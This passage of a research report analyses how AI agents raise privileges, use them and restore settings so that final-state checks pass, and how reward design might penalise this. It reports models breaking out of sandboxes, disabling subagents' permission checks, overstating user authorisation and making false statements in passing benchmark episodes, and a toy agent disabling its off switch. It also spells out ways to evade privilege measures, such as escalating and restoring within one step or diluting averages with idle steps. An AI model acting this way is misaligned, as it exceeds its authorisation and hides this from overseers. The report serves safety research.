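More recent models do much better in at least one kind of test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes scenarios in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and checked whether the model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The gap between the last two is too small to mean much.

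Some of that fall might come from models recognising a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) cites results from a separate set of tests, Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. Researchers' tools indicated that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and that this shaped a real choice, in 43% of the audit's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Test awareness probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since 43% isn't far above 36% or the 35% recorded for Mythos 5.1, but nobody outside the company can work out how much it explains.

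Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes rare cases, found by monitoring actual use, in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started subagents (other agents working under its direction) with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. During external testing, it also exploited a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rates this incident as low in severity.

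The subagents could allow something very like transient escalation. If only the subagent has the looser permissions, they disappear when it finishes, and the main agent's settings never change. No command is needed to restore the permissions, so a search for one would miss the episode, just as it would when a token expires.

### Whether anyone has measured the whole chain

The full behavior has four stages: the agent raises its privileges, uses them, restores the old setting and conceals what it did. There is more evidence for some stages than for others.

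| Evidence | Escalates | Uses | Restores | Conceals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-disabling workaround (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Leaked answer (Anthropic) | By accident | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disguised elevation (Anthropic) | Tried | No | No | Tried |
| Flagged training episodes (Anthropic) | Yes | Not counted separately | Not counted | Not counted |
| ToolPrivBench (Yang and colleagues) | Yes, with permitted tools | Yes | Not measured | Not measured |
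| UK test (AISI) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weakened sandbox (Pogorelec) | Yes | Yes | Not counted | Not counted |
| Mythos 5.1 in use (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Not counted | Sometimes overstated its authorisation |

Only the self-disabling workaround has all four, and it is a single episode. None of the rates above is a rate for the whole chain. Nor can anyone calculate one by combining them, because they come from different models and have different denominators. The missing quantity is the share of escalations that the agent later reverses. In symbols, with $E$ for an episode with escalation and use, and $R$ for one with restoration before the check,

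$$P(E \text{ and } R) = P(E) \times P(R \mid E).$$

The training review gives a rough value for $P(E)$ of about 0.002, if every flagged escalation involved use. $P(R \mid E)$ is known only to be above zero. If it were 1%, one training episode in 50,000 would contain a transient escalation, or about six in a sample of 300,000.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, which followed the discovery that Claude models had broken into real systems during misconfigured tests. A first pass selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as severe. Because the scan was designed to find something else, it can't be used to estimate $P(R \mid E)$, the probability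 that an agent restores its permissions after raising them. The first pass would have missed an agent that did this on a machine with no internet connection. To estimate the probability, a developer would have to record permissions at every step and follow each escalation to the end of its episode.

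## Why a final-state check misses it, and what training on it rewards

Even a complete comparison of the first and last states can't show that an agent raised its privileges and then restored them, so a developer needs records from during the episode.

### Episodes with the same endpoints

A final-state check is a function $f$ of the starting state and the final state. Some checks also use an expected state, but that is the same for every attempt at a task, so it makes no difference here. If two trajectories begin in the same state and end in the same state, then

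$$f(s_0, s_T) = f(s'_0, s'_{T'}),$$

whatever the agents did in between.

"The agent never exceeded its permissions" is a claim about every step. Let $X_t$ be the set of privileges that the agent uses at step $t$, and let $D_t$ again be the set it has authorisation to use. The claim is then

$$X_t \subseteq D_t \quad \text{for every } t = 1, \dots, T.$$

In episode A, the agent makes itself an administrator and reads two off-limits tables while it repairs a sales report. Another agent could make the same repair with only its ordinary access and leave the database in the same condition. The claim is true of this second agent and false of the agent in A, but $f$ has the same value for both, so the check must either pass both or fail both. Comparing more tables or asking a stronger model to judge the final state doesn't help, because the two final states are the same.

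The argument holds only if an honest episode could have ended the same way. If the repaired report contained a figure that appears only in the off-limits tables, an honest agent could have produced it only by luck, and checking for that figure would probably catch the escalation. The argument also depends on what the designers include in the state. Barres and colleagues include the whole history of the episode, so under their definition the two episodes end in different states. A function of the final state could then tell them apart, but only by using the record of the steps.

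### Charging for privilege and refunding it

A designer might respond by scoring every step, subtracting points whenever the agent gains privilege and returning points whenever it gives some up. Returning the points makes the penalty useless, even though it seems reasonable because programs should drop privileges they no longer need.

Let $L(s)$ be the number of levels the agent has above its ordinary one in state $s$. The charge at step $t$ is $L(s_t) - L(s_{t-1})$, which is negative when the agent gives privilege up. Over the whole episode, the charges add up to

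$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[L(s_t) - L(s_{t-1})\big] = \big[L(s_1) - L(s_0)\big] + \big[L(s_2) - L(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[L(s_T) - L(s_{T-1})\big].$$

Every intermediate value appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, leaving

$$L(s_T) - L(s_0).$$

This is a telescoping sum. In episode A, the agent loses 4 at step 40, when it rises from level 1 to level 5, and regains 4 at step 46. The other 98 steps add nothing, so the total is zero. In episode D, the agent loses 1 twelve times and regains 1 twelve times, which also adds up to zero. The designer has scored all hundred steps, but the total still depends only on the first and last levels.

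Discounting changes this slightly. Reinforcement learning often gives less weight to later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a number just below 1. If $\gamma = 0.99$, the refund in episode A arrives six steps after the charge and is worth only 94.1% as much. The fraction of the charge that remains is

$$1 - 0.99^6 \approx 0.059.$$

The agent's penalty is therefore about 5.9% of the original, or 0.23 instead of 4. In episode B, where the agent holds level 5 for only one step, the penalty is 1% of the original, or 0.04.

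The remainder is really a small charge for holding privilege. When the agent starts and ends at its ordinary level, rearranging the discounted sum gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t \big[L(s_t) - L(s_{t-1})\big] = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t L(s_t).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, each extra privilege level lowers the reward by 0.01 per step before discounting. This penalty is a side effect of the discount factor, which the designer probably chose for another purpose, and it disappears if $\gamma = 1$. A penalty that is never reversed wouldn't cancel in this way.

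### The same cancellation in reward shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers have used this cancellation deliberately. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, but the agent may learn to collect them and neglect the goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for making progress on a bicycle, and it learned to ride in circles. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball might learn to touch it, move away and touch it again.

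Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to extra rewards that lacked a particular form. They proved that a designer can safely add

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ and the potential $\Phi$ is any fixed function of the state. Under the theorem's conditions, adding $F$ doesn't change which behaviour earns the most. Riding in a circle brings the bicycle back to the same potential, so it earns nothing extra.

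The total shows why. If $G$ is the original discounted reward for a trajectory, *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the reward after shaping as

$$G' = G + \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Setting $\Phi = -L$ turns $F$ into a charge on privilege. It differs from the plain charge by the factor $\gamma$, which removes the 5.9% remainder. In episode A, the agent loses 3.96 when it rises, gains 0.04 at each of the next five steps, and gains 4 when it drops. After discounting, these sum to exactly zero. This cancellation makes the charge useless against an agent that escalates and restores, though it is also what makes shaping safe for the bicycle.

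*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that adding any other kind of reward may change the best behaviour unless the designer knows more about the environment. A penalty that discourages escalation must change the best behaviour, so its designer has to check what else it changes. For example, the penalty might make an agent avoid privileges that its user had approved.

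*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that in finite episodes, the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ depends on where the episode ends, so it can affect which behaviour is best. The charge with refunds then acts as a final-state check on permissions. If the agent in episode A were still at level 5 after step 100, it would lose $4 \times 0.99^{100}$, or about 1.46, in reward, whereas an agent that restored its level would lose nothing.

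The usual correction sets the potential to zero in every final state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why: each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last state to subtract its potential. For a privilege charge, this correction makes matters worse, because the agent gets its refund when the episode ends even if it keeps its administrator access.

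### What the rewards favour

A penalty for ending with changed permissions gives the agent a reason to restore them. Whether it also leaves the agent a reason to escalate depends on four premises:

1. Escalating makes the agent more likely to complete its task.
2. Restoring the original settings costs little.
3. The check compares only the endpoints, and permission settings are part of what it compares.
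4. The agent tries the strategy often enough in training for the reward to reinforce it.

If all four hold, training will make the agent more likely to escalate and restore.

Suppose an agent completes a task 50% of the time with its authorised access and 90% of the time if it escalates. A completed task earns 1. A changed final state costs 0.5, and the extra work of restoring the settings costs 0.02. The average payoffs are

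$$\begin{aligned}
\text{stay within authorisation:} &\quad 0.5 \\
\text{escalate and keep the access:} &\quad 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4 \\
\text{escalate and restore:} &\quad 0.9 - 0.02 = 0.88
\end{aligned}$$

The penalty makes escalating and keeping the access worse than working honestly, as its designer presumably intended. But escalating and restoring is better than both. Different penalties change only the payoff for keeping the access:

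| Penalty for a changed final state | Stay within authorisation | Escalate and keep | Escalate and restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

A penalty of zero corresponds to a check that doesn't cover permissions. The agent then has no reason to restore anything, and it gets slightly more reward for keeping its access. The cancelled login tokens that Liu and Lu studied in AppWorld were only partly covered by the check. A penalty of 0.9 corresponds to a strict comparison that fails the whole episode over one leftover setting.

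The size of the penalty matters more if restoration sometimes fails, as it did with some of the undo methods that Waghmare and Sufi tested. If restoration fails with probability $q$ and the penalty is 0.5, escalating and trying to restore earns an average reward of $0.88 - 0.5q$. That beats honest work as long as $q$ is below 0.76, so even an agent that fails three times out of four comes out slightly ahead. With a penalty of 5, $q$ would have to be below 0.076. A large penalty can deter an unreliable agent, but it has no effect on one that restores its settings reliably. To deter that agent, a designer would need a penalty that averages more than 0.38 and applies even when the agent restores its settings.

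### How realistic the premises are

An agent gains from escalating only if its authorised access limits its success at the task. If it could complete the task honestly 90% of the time, its expected reward would be 0.9, compared with 0.88 for escalating and then restoring its privileges, so training would favour honest work. Such a limit is most plausible in tasks with missing access, broken tools or deliberately hidden information. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview fits this. Developers can weaken the incentive by repairing or removing training tasks that no agent could complete honestly.

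The cost of restoring is usually one more command, but some training methods make extra commands expensive. *EnvFactory* (2026) trains tool-using agents with a reward of the form

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \lambda P_{\text{length}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{traj}}$ measures how well the agent's tool calls match a reference sequence, $R_{\text{state}}$ compares the final databases, $P_{\text{length}}$ penalises long sequences, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the weights. An agent that escalates and restores makes at least two extra calls, so it is likely to score worse on both the match and the length. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the 40-point gain in success adds only 0.2 to the reward, and these losses could outweigh it. However, the reward doesn't measure privilege, so an honest agent that takes an unusual route is penalised in the same way, and an escalation that saves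 several calls might still increase the total reward.

Some training environments, such as AppWorld, grade only the starting and final states, but others use more information. *Agent World Model* (2026) uses code to compare the database before and after each run, but a language model that also reads the trajectory makes the final decision. Its designers added the model to handle faults in their simulated environments, such as timeouts. The model could detect an escalation, but its decision would depend on whether its instructions treated one as a failure. *Learning What to Change* (2026), which trains teaching agents, uses state checks that depend on the starting state and on what the agent's tools returned during the run. These checks concern the teaching materials, not the agent's privileges.

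### Passing episodes that broke the rules

Several research groups have gone back over episodes that a benchmark had passed and graded the steps as well. For a study published in March 2026, Cao and colleagues ran three models on the retail and airline tasks in τ-bench, with four attempts at each task. In their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, GPT-5 acts as a judge. It reads the policy, the reference information for the task and the full transcript, and decides whether the agent:

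- obeyed the policy
- described the policy correctly
- did what it claimed to have done
- reported data accurately
- respected the customer's stated wishes
- answered the customer's questions

Each answer $I_j$ is 1 for yes or 0 for no. If $U$ is the benchmark's own verdict, the new verdict is

$$U' = U \cdot I_1 \cdot I_2 \cdot I_3 \cdot I_4 \cdot I_5 \cdot I_6,$$

so a single violation cancels a success. The results were:

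| Model | Domain | Passed the benchmark | Passed without a violation | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the benchmark's retail tasks, but lower once violations counted. The judge seems fairly reliable, since Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes it flagged and confirmed 124.

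Many of the violations were false statements rather than forbidden actions. In one episode, GPT-5 looked up a customer who claimed to be a Gold member and found that her membership was "regular", but still described her as a Gold member when it transferred her to a human. The episode passed because the benchmark required only that the agent look her up and leave the database unchanged. A Kimi episode came closer to exceeding the agent's authorisation. The customer had agreed to a refund by certificate, but the system rejected that method, and the agent put the money on a gift card without asking again. Disallowed actions and decisions made up between 24% and 35% of the errors in the airline episodes that passed, depending on the model. The six-part test gives them the same weight as an unanswered question.

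Comparing databases can also penalise good work. In another airline task, GPT-5 refused three changes that the policy didn't allow and offered to make a new booking, which the policy allowed. The simulated customer accepted the offer but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking and the episode passed. Cao and colleagues point out that the episode would have failed if the agent had made the booking, because the check treated any change to the database as an error.

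Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, automated the search for violations with AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract explicit rules from an agent's instructions and check transcripts against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 58 episodes with a perfect τ²-bench score, and 48 of these (83%) contained at least one violation. Many violations were minor. Of 723 violations that AgentPex recorded for Claude, 449 consisted of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. In another 11 cases, the agent did arithmetic itself when its instructions required a calculator. o4-mini had a more serious problem, skipping a required identity check seven times before changing a customer's account.

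The rate depends heavily on what researchers count. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used five categories of anomaly, including writing data before resolving an ambiguity and ignoring an error before taking a riskier step. The researchers labelled 2,904 of 31,135 passing runs (9.3%) as anomalous. The tasks also differed. Over 99% of all runs passed, so a pass gave almost no information about how an agent had behaved.

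In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a language-model judge missed 12 of 27 safety violations (44%) that a combination of fixed rules and model judgements had caught. They call this a failure of "trajectory-opaque" evaluation, but the judge was given the full conversation, including every tool call. When they added the audit logs, the judge missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. It had the evidence but failed to apply the rules reliably, which is a separate problem from checking only the final state.

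These studies show that outcome grading gives full marks to episodes with violations, but not that training on those marks makes violations more common. Training would do that only if attempts with a violation passed more often than attempts without one. Suppose 27% of both passing and failing attempts contain a certain violation. Under the advantage formula, the passing attempts raise its probability as much as the failing ones lower it.

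Sharma and colleagues' data suggest that some violations are associated with failure. On rules about what an agent writes, episodes that failed the benchmark averaged 56.9 out of 100, compared with 70.2 for those that passed. Training on outcomes might make such violations rarer, but it might make escalation more common if escalation helps the agent succeed, because attempts that contain it would then pass more often. None of the categories used by Cao, Sharma, Liu and their colleagues covers restoring a permission, so their rates don't measure how often agents do it.

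### Whether training would produce the strategy

Simple agents can learn to undo their own actions to escape a penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested this in the conveyor belt world mentioned earlier. The agent was penalized at every step for any difference from the state that would have existed if it had done nothing. With several versions of this penalty, it learned to put the vase back after collecting its reward.

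Some versions didn't penalise reversible changes, and with those the agent left the vase where it was safe. Similarly, an agent has nothing to gain by restoring its permissions if the check ignores them. The agent also left the vase there when the penalty compared the current state with the starting state. That comparison may not help with permissions, because a setting that nobody else changes would still have its starting value if the agent had done nothing.

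Krakovna and colleagues' agent had a small world to explore. It began by choosing every action at random, then chose fewer at random over the course of 9,000 episodes. A language model can't try every possible sequence of commands. It mostly tries things it already had some tendency to do, so training can reinforce escalation only if the model sometimes escalates already.

Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview's training suggests that escalation occurred in about 0.2% of episodes. At that rate, a group of eight attempts has about a 1.6% chance of containing an escalation, and a group of 32 has about a 6.2% chance. A training run with 10,000 groups of eight would include about 160 such groups, which seems enough for training to reinforce escalation if it increases the reward.

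However, the agent has to combine escalation with restoration. In the example with a penalty of 0.5, escalating without restoring pays less than honest work, so training could suppress escalation before the agent learns to restore. Let $r$ be the probability that the agent restores its settings after escalating. Escalation pays more than honest work on average if

$$0.88r + 0.4(1-r) > 0.5,$$

which requires $r$ to be above about 0.21. With a penalty of 0.9, $r$ would have to exceed about 0.57. A smaller penalty makes the strategy easier to learn in stages. At 0.3, escalating pays even without restoration, so training could reinforce escalation first and restoration later.

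A model may also restore settings out of habit. Programmers often delete temporary files and drop privileges after using them, and a model that has learned from their code may do the same without being rewarded for it. The comment about clean file comparisons in Mythos Preview's self-disabling workaround is compatible with this. If restoration is a habit, it is weaker evidence that the agent has learned to get around a check. But the habit would also raise the expected reward for escalation. In the example, a model that already restores its settings 30% of the time is above the 21% threshold, so training would favour escalation from the start.

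A developer could test the two explanations by training two copies of the same model, one with a grader that compares permission settings and one with a grader that ignores them. If restoration is only a habit, both copies should restore their settings at similar rates, including after escalations that the user approved. If the reward causes it, the copy whose grader compares permissions should restore them more often as training continues, without restoring settings that the grader ignores.

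## Measures that add up privilege over the whole episode

A trajectory measure can still penalize an agent for extra privilege after the agent restores its settings, provided that the grader never cancels the penalty. A program records the agent's privilege level at every step, and a formula turns the record into a score. A developer can use the score to flag episodes for review or subtract it from the training reward.

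### Five measures

Let $L_t$ be the number of levels the agent has above its ordinary one at step $t$, so that $L_t = 4$ when the agent holds level 5, and let $L_0 = 0$. Let $n_t$ be the number of protected operations that the agent carries out at step $t$. Five simple measures are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total extra privilege over time} &= \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t \\
\text{peak} &= \max_t L_t \\
\text{sum of rises} &= \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(L_t - L_{t-1},\, 0) \\
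\text{sum of all changes} &= \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lvert L_t - L_{t-1} \rvert \\
\text{protected operations} &= \sum_{t=1}^{T} n_t
\end{aligned}$$

In episode A, the agent is four levels above its ordinary level for six steps, so its total is 24. The last column of the table is for an agent that acts the same way but never restores its access. It holds level 5 for 61 steps, from step 40 to step 100, so its total is 244.

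| Measure | A | B | C | D | E | A without restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total over time | 24 | 4 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 244 |
| Peak | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum of rises | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum of all changes | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 0 | 4 |
| Protected operations | 2 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 2 |

All five measures detect A, B and D, which the final-state check passes, but which one ranks worst depends on the measure. D ranks last by the peak, because the agent never goes far above its ordinary level, but first by the sum of rises and the count of operations. B never scores higher than A, although the one secret the agent reads in B may matter more than both tables it reads in A.

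C always scores the same as A because the formulas contain nothing about permission. If $G_t$ is the number of extra levels that the user has authorised at step $t$, a designer can replace $L_t$ with

$$\max(L_t - G_t,\, 0),$$

which is zero throughout C. Someone still has to supply $G_t$. E scores zero because no formula can recover what the environment's records leave out.

### Charging for changes and for time

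The last column matters because a training penalty should give an agent that has already escalated a reason to give up its extra access. Under the sum of all changes, restoring the original privileges doubles the penalty from 4 to 8, so the agent does better by remaining an administrator. The sum of rises is 4 whether or not the agent restores them, so it gives the agent no reason to do so.

Charging for rises and for time together solves both problems. Take the earlier example, in which an agent completes its task 50% of the time honestly and 90% of the time by escalating, a completed task earns 1, and restoring the settings costs 0.02. Suppose also that no final-state check covers permissions. Working honestly earns 0.50 on average, and the other strategies earn:

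| Charge | Escalate and restore, as in A | Escalate and keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 per level changed, in either direction | −0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 per level raised | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 per level for each step held | 0.64 | −1.54 |
| 0.15 per level raised and 0.01 per level for each step | 0.04 | −2.14 |

Only the last row ranks honest work first and keeping the access last. The time charge alone is too small to deter a brief escalation. At 0.01 per level per step, the agent in B would lose only 0.04.

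The combined charge has a flaw of its own, which appears when an agent needs extra privilege more than once. If there are $g$ steps between two uses, lowering the privilege in between saves $0.01g$ per level, but raising it again costs 0.15 per level. Lowering it pays only if

$$g > \frac{0.15}{0.01} = 15.$$

The agent in D loses 2.04 for its twelve short rises. It would lose only 1.05 if it rose to level 2 once and stayed there for 90 steps, so the penalty favours the longer hold, contrary to MITRE's advice. Setting the penalties for rises and time both to 0.05 would cut the break-even gap to one step, and the agent in B would still lose 0.40, which is enough to deter it in this example. But the agent that kept level 5 for 61 steps would lose 12.4, and a penalty that large could outweigh everything else in the reward.

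Penalties for time spent with raised privileges are also weak near the end of an episode. An agent that makes itself an administrator at step 100 and leaves the setting in place has a total of only 4, the same as B. A designer who uses these penalties should therefore also keep a final-state check on permissions.

### Lowering the score without reducing the harm

Any total over time gives less weight to short uses of raised privilege, however damaging they are. An agent trained against such a total might learn to do its forbidden work faster. It could write one script that raises its access, copies a database and restores the setting within a single step. If privilege were recorded only between commands, the record would then show $L_t = 0$ throughout.

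The peak has a different weakness, which is that further use of the highest level doesn't add to the score. Once an agent has held level 5 for one step, it can stay there for the rest of the episode and carry out a thousand protected operations without raising its score. Krakovna and colleagues found a similar fault in a penalty based on whether the agent could still get back to an earlier state. The penalty reached its maximum after any irreversible action, so it was the same for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. In one of their small simulated worlds, an agent had to move a box to reach its goal. It could push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route that left the box movable. Both counted as irreversible, because the agent ended up on the other side of the box either way, and the agent learned to push the box into the corner.

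Averages are easy to dilute. *IPO* (2019), a paper on reinforcement learning with limits, includes constraints on the mean cost per step:

$$\frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_T}{T},$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$. With extra privilege as the cost, episode A averages 0.24. If the agent then adds 100 idle steps, the average falls to 0.12, and after 1,100 idle steps it is 0.02. The agent has done exactly the same things with its administrator access. A total doesn't have this problem, though it does grow with the length of honest work that needs extra access.

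Counting protected operations avoids some of these tricks because it measures use directly. But it requires a list of those operations, and the count depends on what the designers treat as one operation. An agent that fetches a thousand customer records with one query might score 1, while an agent that fetches two records separately scores 2.

### Impact penalties and their baselines

Most of these measures have a counterpart in research on impact penalties, which began with simple agents in simulated grids. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use, the agent receives, at every step,

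$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state is from it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the state at the beginning of the episode.
- The inaction baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing all episode.
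- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing at its latest step only.

Suppose $d$ is the difference in privilege level and nobody else changes the agent's permissions. The starting-state and inaction baselines then both give the total over time. In episode A, the penalty under either baseline is 4 at each of six steps, or 24 in total. The stepwise baseline gives the sum of all changes, because an agent that does nothing stays at its current level. Its penalty is 4 when the agent's privilege rises and 4 when it drops.

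Researchers introduced the stepwise baseline to stop agents from undoing their own work, as when the robot puts the vase back on the conveyor belt. It does this well, but it also removes the agent's reason to undo things that it should undo. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. The robot receives a single penalty, when it opens the door, for the vase that the wind may later knock over, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. Similarly, the penalty gives an agent that has made itself an administrator no reason to give up those privileges.

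The starting-state and inaction baselines differ when somebody else acts. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. With two of the three distance measures they tested, the starting-state baseline led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would also have counted as a change. Similarly, an administrator might tighten an agent's access halfway through an episode. A penalty for any difference from the starting state would then penalize the agent for the administrator's decision until the agent reversed it. Penalizing only access above the starting level avoids this.

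### Measuring what an agent could do

A privilege level is a crude summary of an agent's power, and two of these penalties try to measure that power more generally. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability averages, over all states, how much harder each has become to reach. If $R(x; y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states, the penalty is

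$$d(s_t;\, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

This formula penalizes an agent for losing options but not for gaining them, which suits side effects such as a broken vase but not privilege escalation. An agent that becomes an administrator can reach more states, so the formula may not penalize the escalation. It may even penalize the agent for giving up the access.

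Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count changes in both directions. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and measures how much each action changes its ability to pursue them:

$$\text{penalty}(s, a) = \sum_{i} \lvert Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \rvert.$$

Here $Q_i(s, a)$ is the maximum discounted reward the agent could collect on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would miss an agent that disables its off switch and so keeps options it would otherwise have lost.

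In tests of the design in five grid worlds, an agent with the stepwise baseline, penalties for both gains and losses, and nine-step planning got the best outcome in all five. Changing one of these choices at a time led to failures. With the inaction baseline, the agent put the vase back on the belt, and with a penalty for losses only, it disabled the off switch.

Without planning ahead, the penalty also failed in the off-switch world, for a reason that matters for escalation. The agent had two steps in which to disable the switch before it shut down. Suppose the only extra goal is to stay on, which earns 1 per step, and $\gamma = 0.996$. Then

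$$Q(\text{disable}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} = 250, \qquad Q(\varnothing) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 249.$$

The penalty is only 1, because an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch on the next step. Planning ahead solves this by comparing what happens after several steps of doing nothing, by which time the switch has worked.

The same fix probably wouldn't work for permissions. If an agent can make itself an administrator at any time, it can still do so after nine idle steps. Its attainable reward is therefore almost the same whether it escalates now or not, so the method would penalize escalation very little. A plain count of current privilege levels is less general, but it changes when the agent escalates.

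*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the approach to language-model agents, replacing the $Q$ values with scores from other evaluators.

### Limits on cost

Instead of setting a price, a designer can set a limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives the standard formulation, the constrained Markov decision process. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost below a limit $d$:

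$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions), $J$ is its expected total reward and $J_C$ is its expected total cost. Training programs often enforce the limit with a penalty weight on cost that adjusts automatically, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right weight. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies this idea to the kind of group-based training described earlier. The weight goes up when average cost exceeds the limit and comes down when average cost is below it.

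An expected cost can hide a lot, however. Suppose the cost is total extra privilege over time and the limit is 1. If 4% of episodes look like A and the rest are clean, the average is $0.04 \times 24 = 0.96$, and the policy meets the limit. The training program would have no reason to reduce the rate any further. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025), which trains language models to use fewer tokens (the chunks of text they process), applies its limit to every trajectory instead. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does likewise for agents that pay for their tools, with the reward

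$$R = J \cdot \mathbb{I}\left(\sum_t \text{Cost}(a_t) \le B\right).$$

$J$ is now the quality of the answer, $B$ is the budget, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the agent stays within the budget and 0 otherwise. With a privilege budget of 10, an agent behaving as in A would score zero, but one behaving as in B would get full marks. Since B involves reading a secret, the budget for unauthorised privilege should probably be zero.

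The exact form of the penalty affects what an agent learns, as a comparison by Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, shows for ordinary resources. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, with budgets for tokens, tool calls or steps. After every turn, the program told the agent how much of its budget remained. The agents learned to adapt their spending to the stated budget, including budgets they hadn't met in training. The study compared eleven training objectives, some of which would work badly for privilege:

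- One objective gives zero reward to any episode over budget. A failed episode within budget also earns zero, so an agent that expects to fail has nothing to lose by overspending. With privilege, it would have nothing to lose by escalating.
- Another gives −1 to any episode over budget. It generally produced the best compliance, measured by how often agents kept to their budgets without a program to stop them.
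- A third learns a separate price for each budget, based on how often the agent exceeds it, but caps the price at 1. An overspending success therefore never scores below a failure within budget.

The cap in the third objective is reasonable for tokens, since a correct answer that took too long still has some value. Applied to privilege, the cap would score a task completed with stolen administrator access at least as high as an honest failure, so the −1 penalty suits escalation better. Lamb and colleagues also warn against pooling limits across budgets, because a policy can then break tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. An agent with a pooled privilege limit could offset escalations on sensitive tasks by avoiding them on easy ones.

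A designer can set several limits at once. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) trains medical agents with separate cost terms for safety and for the expense of diagnosis. Separate limits on reading secrets and on changing settings would stop an agent from doing less of one to make room for more of the other.

### Training agents to use less authority

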